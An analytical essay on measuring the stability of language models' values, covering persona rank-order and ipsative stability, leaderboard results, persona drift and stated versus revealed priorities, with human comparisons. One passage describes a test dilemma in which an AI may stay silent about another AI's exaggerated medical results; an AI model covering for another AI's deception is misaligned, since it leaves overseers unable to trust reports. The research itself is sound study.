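The figures depend strongly on the size of the model, at least in some families.

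| Family | 1 to 4 billion parameters | 7 or 8 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | .02 (1B), .31 (3B) | .55 | – | .76 (version 3.1), .81 (version 3.3) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | .06 (3B) | .29 | – | .81 (72B) |
| Qwen3 | .66 (4B) | .72 | .74 | .68 (235B) |

Among the Qwen3 models, the one with 4 billion parameters reaches exactly .660, and the largest scores slightly lower than the one with 8 billion. Scores also vary between families at the same size. Of two models with 14 billion parameters, Microsoft's phi-4 scores .099 and a Qwen2.5 model scores .655. Newer models don't always score higher. Llama 4 Scout scores .497, well below the older Llama 3.1 70B, and Mistral Large fell from .779 in its July 2024 version to .706 in its November 2024 version.

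Small differences from .66 could come from the choice of personas. With 50 personas, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a single correlation of .66 runs from about .47 to .79. The published figures are more precise because they average many correlations, but they all come from the same 50 personas, and another 50 would give somewhat different results. Qwen3-235B's .68 is therefore no evidence that it differs from the young adults. A correlation of .81 probably does reflect a more stable order.

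The old and new coefficients also come from different tests. Flowers Team made the following changes, among others.

- **Personas.** The 50 personas are a new population with equal numbers of men and women.
- **Contexts.** In the 2024 study all personas had a conversation on the same topic. On the leaderboard each of the 50 personas gets its own, and a set of 50 contexts forms what the team calls a chunk. Five of the nine chunks begin with posts from the discussion site Reddit, sorted by length, and the longest contexts reach 6,000 tokens.
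- **Conversation partners.** The chess and grammar topics remain, with the same topic for everyone. In these the second copy of the model plays another persona from the population instead of a human user.
- **No conversation.** In two chunks the questionnaire comes straight after the persona instruction. One of them uses the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire on the same ten values, in place of the PVQ-40.
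- **Answer order.** The team uses a single random order per question, because the results had differed little between orders.

Giving each persona its own context makes the test harder. When everyone chats about chess, any effect that chess has on all the characters cancels out. When Joan of Arc reads a post about a divorce and Elvis reads one about gardening, the difference between the two posts' effects counts as noise. Suppose that the variance between personas is 1, the variance of a topic's general effect is 0.5, and the remaining noise is 0.5. With one topic for everyone, the expected correlation is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or .67. With a separate topic for each persona, it falls to 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or .50, although the model is no less stable. Separate contexts are also closer to the studies of people, since no two of the young adults had the same experiences over the eight years.

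The longer contexts should also make the test harder, given Mixtral's results in long conversations. So should the second questionnaire, because answers can then differ between questionnaires as well as between contexts. The chunk that uses the PVQ-40 without a conversation is easier, since nothing comes between the persona and the questions. The new population could have made the test easier or harder, depending on how much its members differ.

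Two models have results on both tests, and both scored much lower on the new one. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct fell from .43 and .50 to .281, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fell from .28 with the Tolkien characters to .026. Mixtral lost less than half of its coefficient and Mistral lost nearly all of it, so old scores can't be converted into new ones at a fixed rate. But because both models did worse on the new test, an easier test is very unlikely to explain the rise from .50 to .81. The newer models keep simulated people in order better than the 2023 models did, and their advantage is probably larger than the raw difference in scores.

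Coefficients near zero are also easier to interpret here than in the 2023 study, because the leaderboard includes a dummy, which Flowers Team describes as a model that returns a random answer to every question. The dummy and phi-3-medium, a small model from Microsoft, both have a stability of −.009. If a shared preference for certain letters were raising the coefficients, it would probably raise those of weak models most, and they would score well above the dummy.

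It is harder to tell whether the stable scores still measure Schwartz's values. Besides the index of misfit to the circle, the team reports a comparative fit index, which measures how well answers to portraits meant for the same value go together. An index above .90 is acceptable, but no model reaches that level. Qwen2.5-VL-72B comes closest with .845. The index is also very erratic. For phi-4 it ranges from 0 in one chunk of Reddit posts to .828 with no conversation. Even the dummy, whose answers are random, reaches .715 in one chunk, above Llama 3.3 70B's average of .707. Fifty respondents are few for this kind of analysis, and many of the results fall close to multiples of a quarter, which would happen if the team gave the worst possible score whenever one of its four statistical models failed to fit. A high rank-order coefficient therefore shows that a model distinguishes its characters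 consistently, but it is less certain that the scores labelled "tradition" or "security" mean quite what they mean for people.

The August 2026 table has no GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma or DeepSeek model, and its newest entries, such as Qwen3 and Llama 4, date from spring 2025. The team's method is built for models that researchers can download and run, which excludes most commercial ones. It also requires models that can take in more than 8,000 tokens, which may be why Gemma 2 9B, with a limit of 8,000, has a results page on the site but is not in the table. Llama 3.1 405B has a page too and is also missing from the table. GPT-3.5 is the only commercial model for which the team has published rank-order figures. Those figures, .20 and .15, are more than two years old and are no guide to how current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would score.

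### Persona drift in newer models

The leaderboard includes long texts but no long conversations, and nobody seems to have repeated the 43-message test on a newer model. Other researchers have used different measures to study whether personas last.

*Stable Personas* comes closest to a rank-order test. It ran 18-turn conversations with seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played an adult with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of ADHD, or had no specified persona. A neutral partner asked simple questions, and the models rated their own symptoms after 6, 12 and 18 turns. The assigned persona explained 91 per cent of the variance in these ratings, and the number of turns explained none. If the personas were treated as respondents, this would correspond to a rank-order correlation of about .9.

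Such a high figure is not surprising, because the personas differed on a single trait that the instructions spelled out, and they were far apart on it. In a related experiment with single replies, the weak, moderate and strong personas rated themselves 1, 19 and 29 on a scale from 0 to 36. A model can keep this order just by continuing to follow its instructions. The Tolkien characters, by contrast, had to keep their places among 59 others on ten values that no instruction mentioned.

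The ratings by observers, which were other language models that did not know the instructions, were less stable. Over the same conversations, their scores fell for the strong and moderate personas and rose slightly for the weak one, so the personas moved closer together, as Mixtral's characters had. The strong persona's scores also became more scattered, with the standard deviation rising from 2.5 to 3.9. If the conversations went on, the smaller differences and greater noise would both lower a rank-order coefficient. The strong persona's score fell most for GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6.

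Values seem to drift little across conversations once a simulated person has settled into them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave each simulated person a profile based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and compared their position in the first two conversations with their position over all of them. In GPT-4o, 1.9 per cent of the simulated people had drifted by a strict criterion and 0.8 per cent by a lenient one, and the rates were low in the other models too. This measure is biased towards stability because the full history includes the first two conversations.

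As the title suggests, the larger change came earlier. The personas' positions in conversation differed from their assigned profiles, and in all the models they moved towards survival values, the survey's term for values that put economic and physical security first. A uniform shift would leave everyone's rank unchanged, so it need not contradict good rank-order stability, but it would matter to anyone using the personas to estimate a country's average opinion. The researchers do not equate their simulated conversations with the way people's values develop over time.

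The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines three models without a persona and measures how far their internal activity was from the pattern typical of an assistant, during 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several areas. The models stayed close to that pattern in conversations about coding and writing, but all three moved well away from it when the simulated user talked through emotional problems or discussed AI and self-awareness. These measurements concern internal activity, not values, but they suggest that Kovač and colleagues chose fairly undemanding topics. Chess, grammar and a question about the battle of Hastings are much closer to coding than to therapy, and a character might lose its place in the rank order faster in a conversation with someone in distress.

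The number of characters in a conversation also affects how stable each one is. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Baltaji and colleagues in which personas in a group became less stable when instructed to debate.

Training partly remedies this problem. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings, comparing models given only an instruction describing each speaker with models further trained on the speakers' own data. It measured how accurately the intended speaker could be identified from a simulated remark, early and late in a long meeting. Between the early and late turns, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 in the models with instructions alone and 0.080 in the trained models. The change was smaller in the trained models in 12 of 18 comparisons. Their speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, the opposite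 of what happened to Mixtral's characters. The paper's explanation is that a simulated meeting increasingly resembles the training transcripts as it gets longer, which reinforces the model's role, whereas an ordinary conversation would weaken it.

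## Whether a model keeps the same order of priorities among its values

Ipsative stability is how consistently a model orders its own values, such as whether it puts benevolence above power both after a joke and after a game of chess. Researchers can measure this for a default assistant even though they can't rank the assistant against other people. A few models in the 2024 study scored higher than the young adults whom psychologists followed for eight years. These scores are easy to overrate, because much of a score can come from priorities that almost everyone shares.

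### Default assistants

Kovač and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to the 21 models of the 2024 study, without a persona, after each of the five conversation topics. They repeated the questionnaire with 50 random answer orders, for 10,000 answers per model. For each repeat they correlated the order of the ten values between topics, then averaged the correlations. The last column of the table shows the typical number of places (the root mean square) that a value moved in the ranking, calculated from each coefficient with Spearman's formula.

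| Respondent | Ipsative *r* | Typical move, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | .84 | 1.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight | .82 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-72B | .73 | 2.1 |
| Children aged 10–12, over 2 years | .66 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | .62 | 2.5 |
| Young adults, over 8 years | .59 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | .48 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | .47 | 3.0 |
| Phi-2 | .30 | 3.4 |
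| Qwen-7B | .18 | 3.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, base version | .17 | 3.7 |
| Two random orders | 0 | 4.1 |

The children's .66 is an ipsative figure and matches the young adults' rank-order correlation only by coincidence. The people's scores reflect years of change and the models' only a change of topic, so Kovač and colleagues draw conclusions only when a model scores below the people. Such a model is clearly less stable, but a model that scores above them may not be as stable as a person.

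Every model tuned to follow instructions or to chat was more stable than its base version. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, tuning raised the coefficient from .17 to .47. Kovač and colleagues expected this, since tuning trains a model to hold a dialogue and answer questions. A base model simply continues a transcript, and its training doesn't settle who is speaking. Tuning isn't strictly necessary for stability, however, since the base model Qwen-72B reached .73. Tuning also did not reliably improve rank-order stability among personas.

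Kovač and colleagues (2023) found that the ipsative coefficient depends heavily on which contexts researchers compare. For GPT-3.5, it ranged from .05 between the chat and C++ formats to above .9 between some of the music paragraphs. A value of .05 means that the two orders were almost unrelated, but it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3.5 expressed a new set of priorities in C++. It may have expressed almost none, because its profile was much flatter there, and when ten scores lie close together, small errors determine their order.

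### The part of a profile that everyone shares

Schwartz and Bardi reported in 2001 that benevolence, self-direction and universalism rank near the top across many nations, while power, tradition and stimulation rank near the bottom, so even strangers' value profiles correlate.

An invented example with five values shows how large this effect can be. The first column of figures gives the average profile of a whole population, in centred scores. The next two give one persona's scores after each of two conversations, and the last two give those scores minus the average profile.

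| Value | Average profile | Persona after chess | Persona after a joke | Distinctive part, chess | Distinctive part, joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Universalism | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power | −2 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Pearson's correlation between the persona's two profiles is .82, about as high as Mixtral's, even though everything that set the persona apart from the others has reversed. The distinctive parts of the two profiles correlate −1. For example, the persona cared more about power than most others did after chess, and less after a joke.

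Let *M* be the variance of the average profile across the values and *D* the variance of an individual's departures from it. If the departures are unrelated to the average profile, the correlation between one individual's two profiles is

*r* = (*M* + *D* × *r*(distinctive)) / (*M* + *D*)

For two strangers, the departures are unrelated to each other, so *r*(distinctive) is 0 and the correlation is *M* / (*M* + *D*). Calling this baseline *b* gives

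*r* = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *r*(distinctive)

In the table, *M* and *D* are in the ratio 10 to 1, so *b* is .91 and *r* is .91 − .09 = .82. The formula also fits real data. In the fifty-year study of American personality traits, random pairs correlated .25 and individuals correlated .37 with their earlier selves. The formula predicts a distinctive stability of (.37 − .25) / .75 = .16, and the researchers measured .17. The Italian-led study of adolescents' values found an overall stability of .66 and a distinctive stability of .45, which implies a baseline of about .38. If the young adults had the same baseline, their .59 over eight years would imply a distinctive stability of only about .34.

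Doing the same for a default assistant requires choosing a comparison group. The average profile could be that of people, of other chatbots or of the characters the same model can play, and each would give a different baseline. Kovač and colleagues do not report how strongly the profiles of different models correlate. If that correlation were .4, Mixtral's .84 would imply a distinctive stability of .73, but if it were .8, the distinctive stability would be only .20. Recent commercial models probably resemble one another closely, at least on some values. The six models compared under neutral prompts in 2026 all scored within about half a point of one another on power.

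Someone who wants an assistant to apply the same priorities from one day to the next needs a high overall coefficient, even if every other assistant has those priorities too. The distinctive part of the coefficient matters for judging whether a model has a character of its own or can give one to a persona.

### Why characters can keep an order and lose their differences

The split also explains why the Tolkien characters Mixtral played lost their rank order in long conversations while their ipsative stability stayed level. Ipsative stability also stayed level when Mixtral and the other most stable models played no character. At every conversation length, Mixtral was slightly more stable without a character than with one.

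Adding the noise variance *E* to the formula shows how both can happen at once:

rank-order stability = *D* / (*D* + *E*)

ipsative stability = (*M* + *D*) / (*M* + *D* + *E*)

Only the ipsative coefficient contains *M*, the profile that all the characters share. With a noise variance of 1, the fall in rank-order stability from .42 to .16 corresponds to a fall in *D*, the variance between characters, from 0.72 to 0.19. If *M* is 2, a figure chosen for illustration, the ipsative coefficient falls from .73 (2.72 / 3.72) to .69 (2.19 / 3.19). A researcher looking at ipsative stability would barely notice that the characters had lost about three quarters of the variance between them.

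Each point on the ipsative curve compares conversations of the same length, for instance 43 messages about chess with 43 messages about poetry, so the curve can also miss a change in a character's priorities between the start and end of a conversation. If Sauron valued power most at the start of every conversation and benevolence most at the end, his coefficient would still be perfect at both lengths.

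The characters' profiles did drift towards Mixtral's neutral one. Over a long conversation, the order of priorities therefore becomes more like the default assistant's, whichever character the model is playing.

### Two hundred random people

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that models keep a consistent value orientation across role-plays. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3. Each model played 200 imaginary people rather than famous characters, working from short descriptions that gave each person a randomly drawn age, sex, income, religion, occupation, country and other attributes. In each role, the model answered two questionnaires. One was a longer revision of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the other covered five moral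 concerns, such as avoiding harm and respecting authority.

On average, about 60 per cent of a model's answers to a question chose the same one of the six options, whichever persona it was playing. Results from three separate sets of 200 people correlated at about .99 between sets. The order of a model's values without a persona correlated at .90 to .98 with its order under personas.

The .99 correlation shows that 200 personas are enough to find a model's average, but not that the model is rigid. Such a high correlation between sets of different people must come from averages, and averages over 200 respondents are very steady for humans too. If individuals' scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 200 people has a standard error of 1 / √200, or 0.07 points. If the average importance of the values has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the averages of two random groups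 of humans would correlate .49 / (.49 + .005), or .99.

The better evidence for rigidity is the concentration of answers. Lee and colleagues measure it with an inertia index for each moral concern,

*I* = 1 − *H* / log₂ 6

where *H* is the entropy of the answers over the six options, a measure of how spread out they are. The index is 1 if all the personas give the same answer and 0 if they use the six options equally often. An even split between two options gives .61. They also measure steerability, the distance between the distribution of answers with personas and without, where 0 means that the personas change nothing. The table shows averages over the seven models.

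| Moral concern | Inertia index | Steerability | Answers on two neighbouring options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .50 | .29 | 91% |
| Avoiding harm | .46 | .29 | 89% |
| Loyalty to the group | .20 | .47 | 68% |
| Authority | .19 | .48 | 66% |
| Purity | .17 | .43 | 62% |

Schwartz's values show a similar contrast. In a subset of three models, the persona's religion shifted tradition scores strongly (*d* = 1.42). Non-religious personas averaged 2.48 and Orthodox ones 4.32 on the six-point scale. Religion moved universalism much less (*d* = 0.32), and the persona's sex moved no value by more than 0.17. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training fixes concerns about harm and fairness but leaves culturally variable ones free to change. They add that the effect of religion may reflect a stereotype that Orthodox people are traditional.

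One of Lee and colleagues' checks gives less support than they claim. When the questions were in random order, the centred score for avoiding harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14, and authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08, almost level with the average. They report a correlation of .77 between the two versions, but the five pairs of published scores correlate at only about .49. The .77 may have been calculated from single questions. The general leaning remains, but its strength seems to depend partly on the order of the questions.

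Lee and colleagues and Kovač and colleagues measured different parts of the value profile, so their findings do not conflict. Averaging over 200 personas cancels what is distinctive about each one and leaves what they share, which is stable. Rank-order stability measures only the differences between personas, which are not stable. Strong inertia helps explain the weak rank-order stability, because it leaves little variance between personas. Lee and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues as evidence that models express stable values across prompts, which fits its ipsative results but not its results for personas.

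Their data also suggest that rank order should be more stable for tradition than for universalism, because religion separates the personas on tradition by almost two points. They did not test this, and since their personas answered single questions outside any conversation, the study can't show whether the personas would drift.

### Stated and revealed priorities

Researchers can ask a model about its priorities in a questionnaire, or give it dilemmas and infer the order from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods on the same 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity. The values come from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

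To find the order of values a model reveals through its choices, the researchers gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental medicine. Reporting the exaggeration serves truthfulness, and keeping quiet protects terminally sick children who would otherwise lose the treatment. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the values behind each action. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action, then ranked the values by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. To find the order a model states, they asked it which of two values was more important, presenting every pair both ways round and in five wordings.

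They compared consistency using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For five complete rankings of 16 values, alpha almost equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings, so it can be read like an ipsative coefficient.

| Model | Alpha, stated order (five wordings) | Alpha, revealed order (five settings) | Correlation between stated and revealed order |
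|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .550 | .762 | −.318 |
| GPT-4o | .629 | .692 | −.115 |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that choices are a more reliable measure than self-report. The stated alphas measure agreement across five wordings of a question, while the revealed alphas measure agreement across dilemmas from the five most common settings, such as healthcare and education. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces the alphas in a survey of value tests, incorrectly describes all four as agreement across five contexts. The wordings also differ in meaning, since acting in favor of a value "in practice" is different from judging it "more important to uphold". The gap between .550 and .762 therefore mixes two sources of variation, and with only two models it is weak evidence that choices are generally steadier.

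The disagreement between the stated and revealed orders is more striking, and noise can't account for it. If single rankings agree at .550, the average of five has a reliability of about .86 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and for .762 it is about .94. Claude's two orders could then correlate as high as √(.86 × .94), or .90, but they correlate at −.32. With 16 values, a correlation has to reach about .50 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the orders are best described as unrelated rather than opposed. Privacy alone accounts for a fair part of the result, because both models ranked it 14th when asked and first when choosing, and a jump of 13 places lowers Spearman's coefficient by .25.

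Some of the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences may come from the dilemmas. A model may rank privacy below truthfulness in the abstract, yet avoid an action that breaches somebody's privacy because such actions often break a rule as well. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the same values and dilemmas to examine how the way of asking affects the gap.

In the dilemmas, three reasoning models kept nearly the same priorities whether the researchers allowed them little or much reasoning. Models of different sizes in the same family also mostly agreed, except in Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral. In *GYROval*, models made the same choice with and without reasoning in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. The order in the dilemmas depended much more on who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the consequences fell on humans than when they fell on other AI systems,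 and privacy 5.9 places higher, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. The two orders were more alike in more capable models.

A model's role can matter as much. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate options and recorded the share of choices, from 0 to 1, that fell on one side of a cultural divide. The share changed by .07 for DeepSeek v3.2 and by .46 for the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max when the models went from advising a user to acting on the user's behalf. The study ranked models against one another and did not test whether each model kept the same order of priorities among its own values (ipsative stability).

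The order also changes with the form of the answer. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* found that models gave more weight to protective values, such as harmlessness, in multiple-choice questions, and more to personal values, such as the user's autonomy, in free replies. Didenko and colleagues cite a starker result from STONIC, another 2026 benchmark, which correlated the order of values in each model's PVQ-40 answers with the order in its free-text replies to everyday situations. The median correlation was .04, so by that measure a model's questionnaire answers would be almost no help in predicting its priorities when it writes.

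Asking a model to adopt a different order of priorities does not work reliably. *DailyDilemmas*, a test built on everyday moral problems, found that system prompts do not steer a model's priorities effectively. *Generative Value Conflicts* found a moderate effect, in which a system prompt that spelled out a target order in detail improved the match to that order by 14 per cent.

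## Whether a change of topic can be compared with years of life

Kovač and colleagues compared the characters that models played in 2024 with young adults whom psychologists had followed for eight years. They didn't claim that a chat about chess resembles eight years of life. They argued that the differences between the two tests all help the model, so one of the possible results still means something. Kovač and colleagues reason as follows:

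1. Years of development are a much greater upheaval than a change of topic, so the people had more reason to change.
2. People of 10 or 20 are still developing, while Gandalf and Abraham Lincoln are well established, so the characters should be easier to keep stable.
3. A model that still scores below the people is therefore less stable than they are. A model that scores above them may owe its lead to the easier test.

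In 2024, every model's characters scored lower than both the children (.57) and the young adults (.66), and Kovač and colleagues concluded that the models had "sub-human" value stability. If the test was easier for the models, their lower scores would still support this conclusion, whereas higher scores would not have shown that they were more stable than humans. But the inference is valid only if nothing in the test works against the models, since that could also explain their low scores.

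### How much of the human figure comes from the years

Döring and Hillbrink (2015), in *Into the wild?*, gave the PVQ-40 to 154 German pupils aged 13 to 15 and repeated it a week later. Half of the pupils watched a film before the second round. The 72 in the control group answered straight away, so their scores show what a week does when researchers do nothing. The published standard deviations are enough to work out the correlation between the two rounds:

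*r* = (*SD*₁² + *SD*₂² − *SD*(change)²) / (2 × *SD*₁ × *SD*₂)

For universalism, the three standard deviations are 0.71, 0.68 and 0.35, which give a correlation of .87. Security has the lowest correlation, .43, and the average over the ten values is .68.

After one ordinary week, these pupils had kept their rank order about as well as the young adults did over eight years. Teenagers probably answer less consistently than people in their twenties, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the children followed from 10 to 12 were younger still, and dividing their .57 by .68 gives .84, close to the corrected .82 for the young adults. The young adults' uncorrected coefficient was .66, which is .34 below 1. If their reliability was .80, as estimated earlier, measurement error accounts for .20 of that gap and the eight years for only .14.

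So years of development disturb people's rank order less than the argument suggests. A chat about chess should disturb it even less, but that is an assumption. Kovač and colleagues write that most people's answers "should not be drastically influenced by the content of a random conversation", but they offer no experiment to support this.

Measurement error may also explain much of the models' shortfall. If the characters' scores had a reliability of .61, correcting for it would raise the highest 2024 coefficient from .50 to .82, the same as the young adults'. A reliability that low is possible, because shuffling the options changes many models' answers. So although the characters' scores were less consistent than people's, the 2024 results don't show that the change of topic was the reason.

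A change of topic may also disturb a model more than it sounds. A twenty-year-old who starts a game of chess still has two decades of memories. In these tests, the model's only instruction to be Gandalf is a single sentence, and the conversation that follows is usually longer. The model learned more about Gandalf in training, but only that sentence prompts it to use what it learned.

### How far apart the characters are

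Characters as different as Sauron and Frodo are easier to rank consistently than two students, which could raise a model's coefficient. At the leaderboard's top coefficient of .81, the variance between personas is about 4.3 times the noise variance. If the same model, with the same noise, played people whose scores were two thirds as widely spread, the formula for ranking personas would give a coefficient of .65, just under the young adults' figure. With half the spread, it would give .52.

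The German pupils' scores on a value had an average standard deviation of about 0.75 points on the six-point scale. The leaderboard's table doesn't give the standard deviation for its personas, so it doesn't show whether their scores are spread one and a half times as widely as those of ordinary people. They easily could be, since the personas were chosen from famous people.

Some of the Tolkien characters in the 2024 study were obscure, though, such as Lungorthin, Thuringwethil and Halbarad, about whom Tolkien wrote little. Kovač and colleagues note that naming a character defines it precisely only if the model's training included enough text about it. A model trained on almost no text about Thuringwethil has to invent her attitude to tradition, and may invent a different one after each conversation. Qwen-72B's coefficient was much lower with the Tolkien characters than with the famous people,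 which fits this explanation. The problem with the famous people was that some were too similar. Six of the 50 were American presidents, and a model could easily reverse the order of Johnson and Kennedy on security without misrepresenting either.

These features work against the models, so a score below the human one is weaker evidence than Kovač and colleagues suggest. Their conclusion about the 2024 models probably still holds because the gap was large and most models scored far from .50, but the head start alone isn't enough to establish it.

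A fictional character such as Gandalf has the same values after a joke as after a poem, so a perfect portrayal would score 1 apart from measurement error. Anyone who wants a model to simulate a population reliably should compare it with that standard, because matching young adults whose values really changed over eight years would not be enough.

### What follows when a model scores higher

On the August 2026 leaderboard, 14 of the 31 models scored above .66. Kovač and colleagues' argument implies that this doesn't establish that they are as stable as people. But the 2024 conclusion no longer applies to these 14 models, because they pass the test that the older models failed.

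The young adults' coefficient is about .82 after correction for measurement error, and the best models reach .81 without any correction. Unless the models' answers are almost free of noise, correcting their figure too would put them ahead. This applies when the models play famous characters. When they play ordinary people, the difference in spread could erase the lead. Researchers could check this by having a model play the actual members of a human panel, using what is known about each of them, and comparing its coefficient with theirs.

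Only half of the original argument applies to a default assistant. Mixtral's ipsative stability of .84 was measured without having it play a character, so playing well-established figures can't explain its advantage over the young adults (.59). The shorter interval and the priorities that most profiles share could explain it.

### Whether the questionnaire measures the same thing

Comparing two stability coefficients makes sense only if both describe the same quantity. A model could rank its characters consistently on all ten values by judging only how good or evil each one is. Its scores for benevolence and power would then be stable, but both would reflect only how good or evil it judged the characters to be.

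Flowers Team publishes the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) as well as the comparative fit index (CFI) and stress, which measures how badly the portraits fit on a plane. The SRMR measures the gap between the correlations in the answers and those the theory implies, and researchers usually want it below about .08. The table groups the 31 models by rank-order stability and gives the range of each index.

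| Rank-order stability | Models | Stress | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above .66 | 14 | .15–.20 | .67–.85 | .10–.30 |
| .10 to .66 | 12 | .18–.26 | .45–.71 | .27–.52 |
| Below .10 | 5 | .25–.29 | .33–.46 | .50–.65 |
| Dummy (random answers) | – | .29 | .38 | .62 |

The models that keep their characters in order also give answers closer to Schwartz's structure, and the least stable models' answers are hardly distinguishable from random ones. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because it disrupts both the rank order and the structure. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that the stable models' high coefficients come from some quirk unrelated to values.

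But even the best models miss the usual standards of fit. Qwen2.5-VL-72B comes closest, with an SRMR of .10, though failed statistical fits may make the averages look worse than they should. People's answers don't fit perfectly either, since Schwartz found all ten values separate in fewer than half of his samples. The table has a row for random answers but none for people. Running the same calculations on 50 human respondents would show how much of the misfit is specific to models.

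Low stress doesn't rule out the good-or-evil explanation, because portraits that differed only along one line would still fit perfectly on a plane. Mixtral's characters did separate mainly into heroes, villains and those in between. If a model's ten scores partly reflect one broad judgement, its coefficients should be compared with those of people's broad groups of values, which tend to be more stable than narrow ones.

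### How people's values vary between situations

A change of topic is more like a person moving from one activity to another than like the passing of years. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes value traits, a person's general priorities, from value states, the priorities that guide one particular act. The PVQ-40 measures traits. The researchers measured states by experience sampling, in which people report on their lives as they go along. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. For a week, 374 people answered questions seven times a day about what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it.

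The data covered 13,873 acts, about 37 per person. The order of importance of values in these moments differed substantially from the order in people's general priorities. Skimina and colleagues conclude that a value's importance at a given moment depends more on the situation than on the person's general ranking. People's ratings formed Schwartz's circle, with compatible values rising together, only when they were doing something they had chosen to do.

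Part of the difference in order may come from the question. Someone washing dishes may well say that protecting nature was unimportant just then, without caring any less about nature. This fits Schwartz's theory, in which a value influences an action only if the situation makes it relevant. Skimina (2020) reports in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* that people who valued tradition practised their religion more often, but those who valued caring for friends and family did not practise more often. While practising, though, people found caring for others more important, perhaps because they were praying for their relatives.

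People therefore also have a gap between general and momentary priorities. The median correlation between models' PVQ-40 answers and their free replies is only .04, but people's general order of priorities also differs from the order in their daily activities. Without a published coefficient for people, we cannot say whose gap is larger.

Research on personality traits has also found that people vary from moment to moment but have steady averages. In *Trait Enactments as Density Distributions*, Fleeson and Law (2015) start from the findings that each person varies surprisingly widely in how strongly they show a trait, and that the differences between people's averages are highly consistent. They then ask whether observers also see this variation or it exists only in people's own reports.

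The two findings are compatible because averaging removes the effect of single situations. If two single moments correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *n* moments correlate at

*r*(*n*) = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If three quarters of the variation in a value state lies within people, scores from two single moments would correlate only .25 across people, but averages over two separate sets of 37 moments would correlate .93.

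A human questionnaire score already resembles an average, because someone who reads that a person likes to be in charge, and asks how similar that is to them, can think of many past occasions. A model that answers after a chat about chess has only that context and its training, so its score is more like a measurement from a single occasion. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation for the 2024 Mixtral characters would rise from .43 between single topics to .79 if researchers averaged their scores over five topics and compared them with averages over five others. After the longest conversations, it would rise from .16 to only .49.

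Averaging over enough contexts would bring any model's figure close to 1 if the model had even slight stable differences, so .79 doesn't prove that Mixtral was as stable as a person. Nobody knows how many contexts would correspond to the memories a person draws on. But a user uses a model in one context at a time, so the single-topic figure is more relevant to them.

People also express different values to different people. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, collected 79 chat histories from 18 people, each with one friend, relative, colleague or group. They split the histories into conversations at two-hour gaps, and a language model rated how strongly the person expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. In one example, a user expressed more achievement, power and self-direction than usual with their advisor.

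A classifier using only the value ratings matched held-out conversations to the right chat partner at twice the odds of guessing. For somebody with four chat partners, it would be right 40 per cent of the time instead of 25. The differences between partners also agreed with those participants had described before seeing any results. The effect is modest and the sample is small, and some of the effect must come from subject matter, because people talk to their advisors about work. Koo and colleagues measured the values people expressed, and someone can express different values to a mother and a boss while holding the same ones.

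### Attempts to change values in half an hour

Researchers have also tried to shift people's values on purpose, which gives an idea of how much a short text or film can do. Döring and Hillbrink showed 82 of their pupils a 33-minute cut of the film *Into the Wild*, in which a young man leaves home to hitchhike and live outdoors, and then had them answer the PVQ-40 a second time. Of the five values the researchers expected to move, two moved significantly more than in the control group. Universalism rose (*d* = 0.40) and conformity fell (*d* = −0.53).

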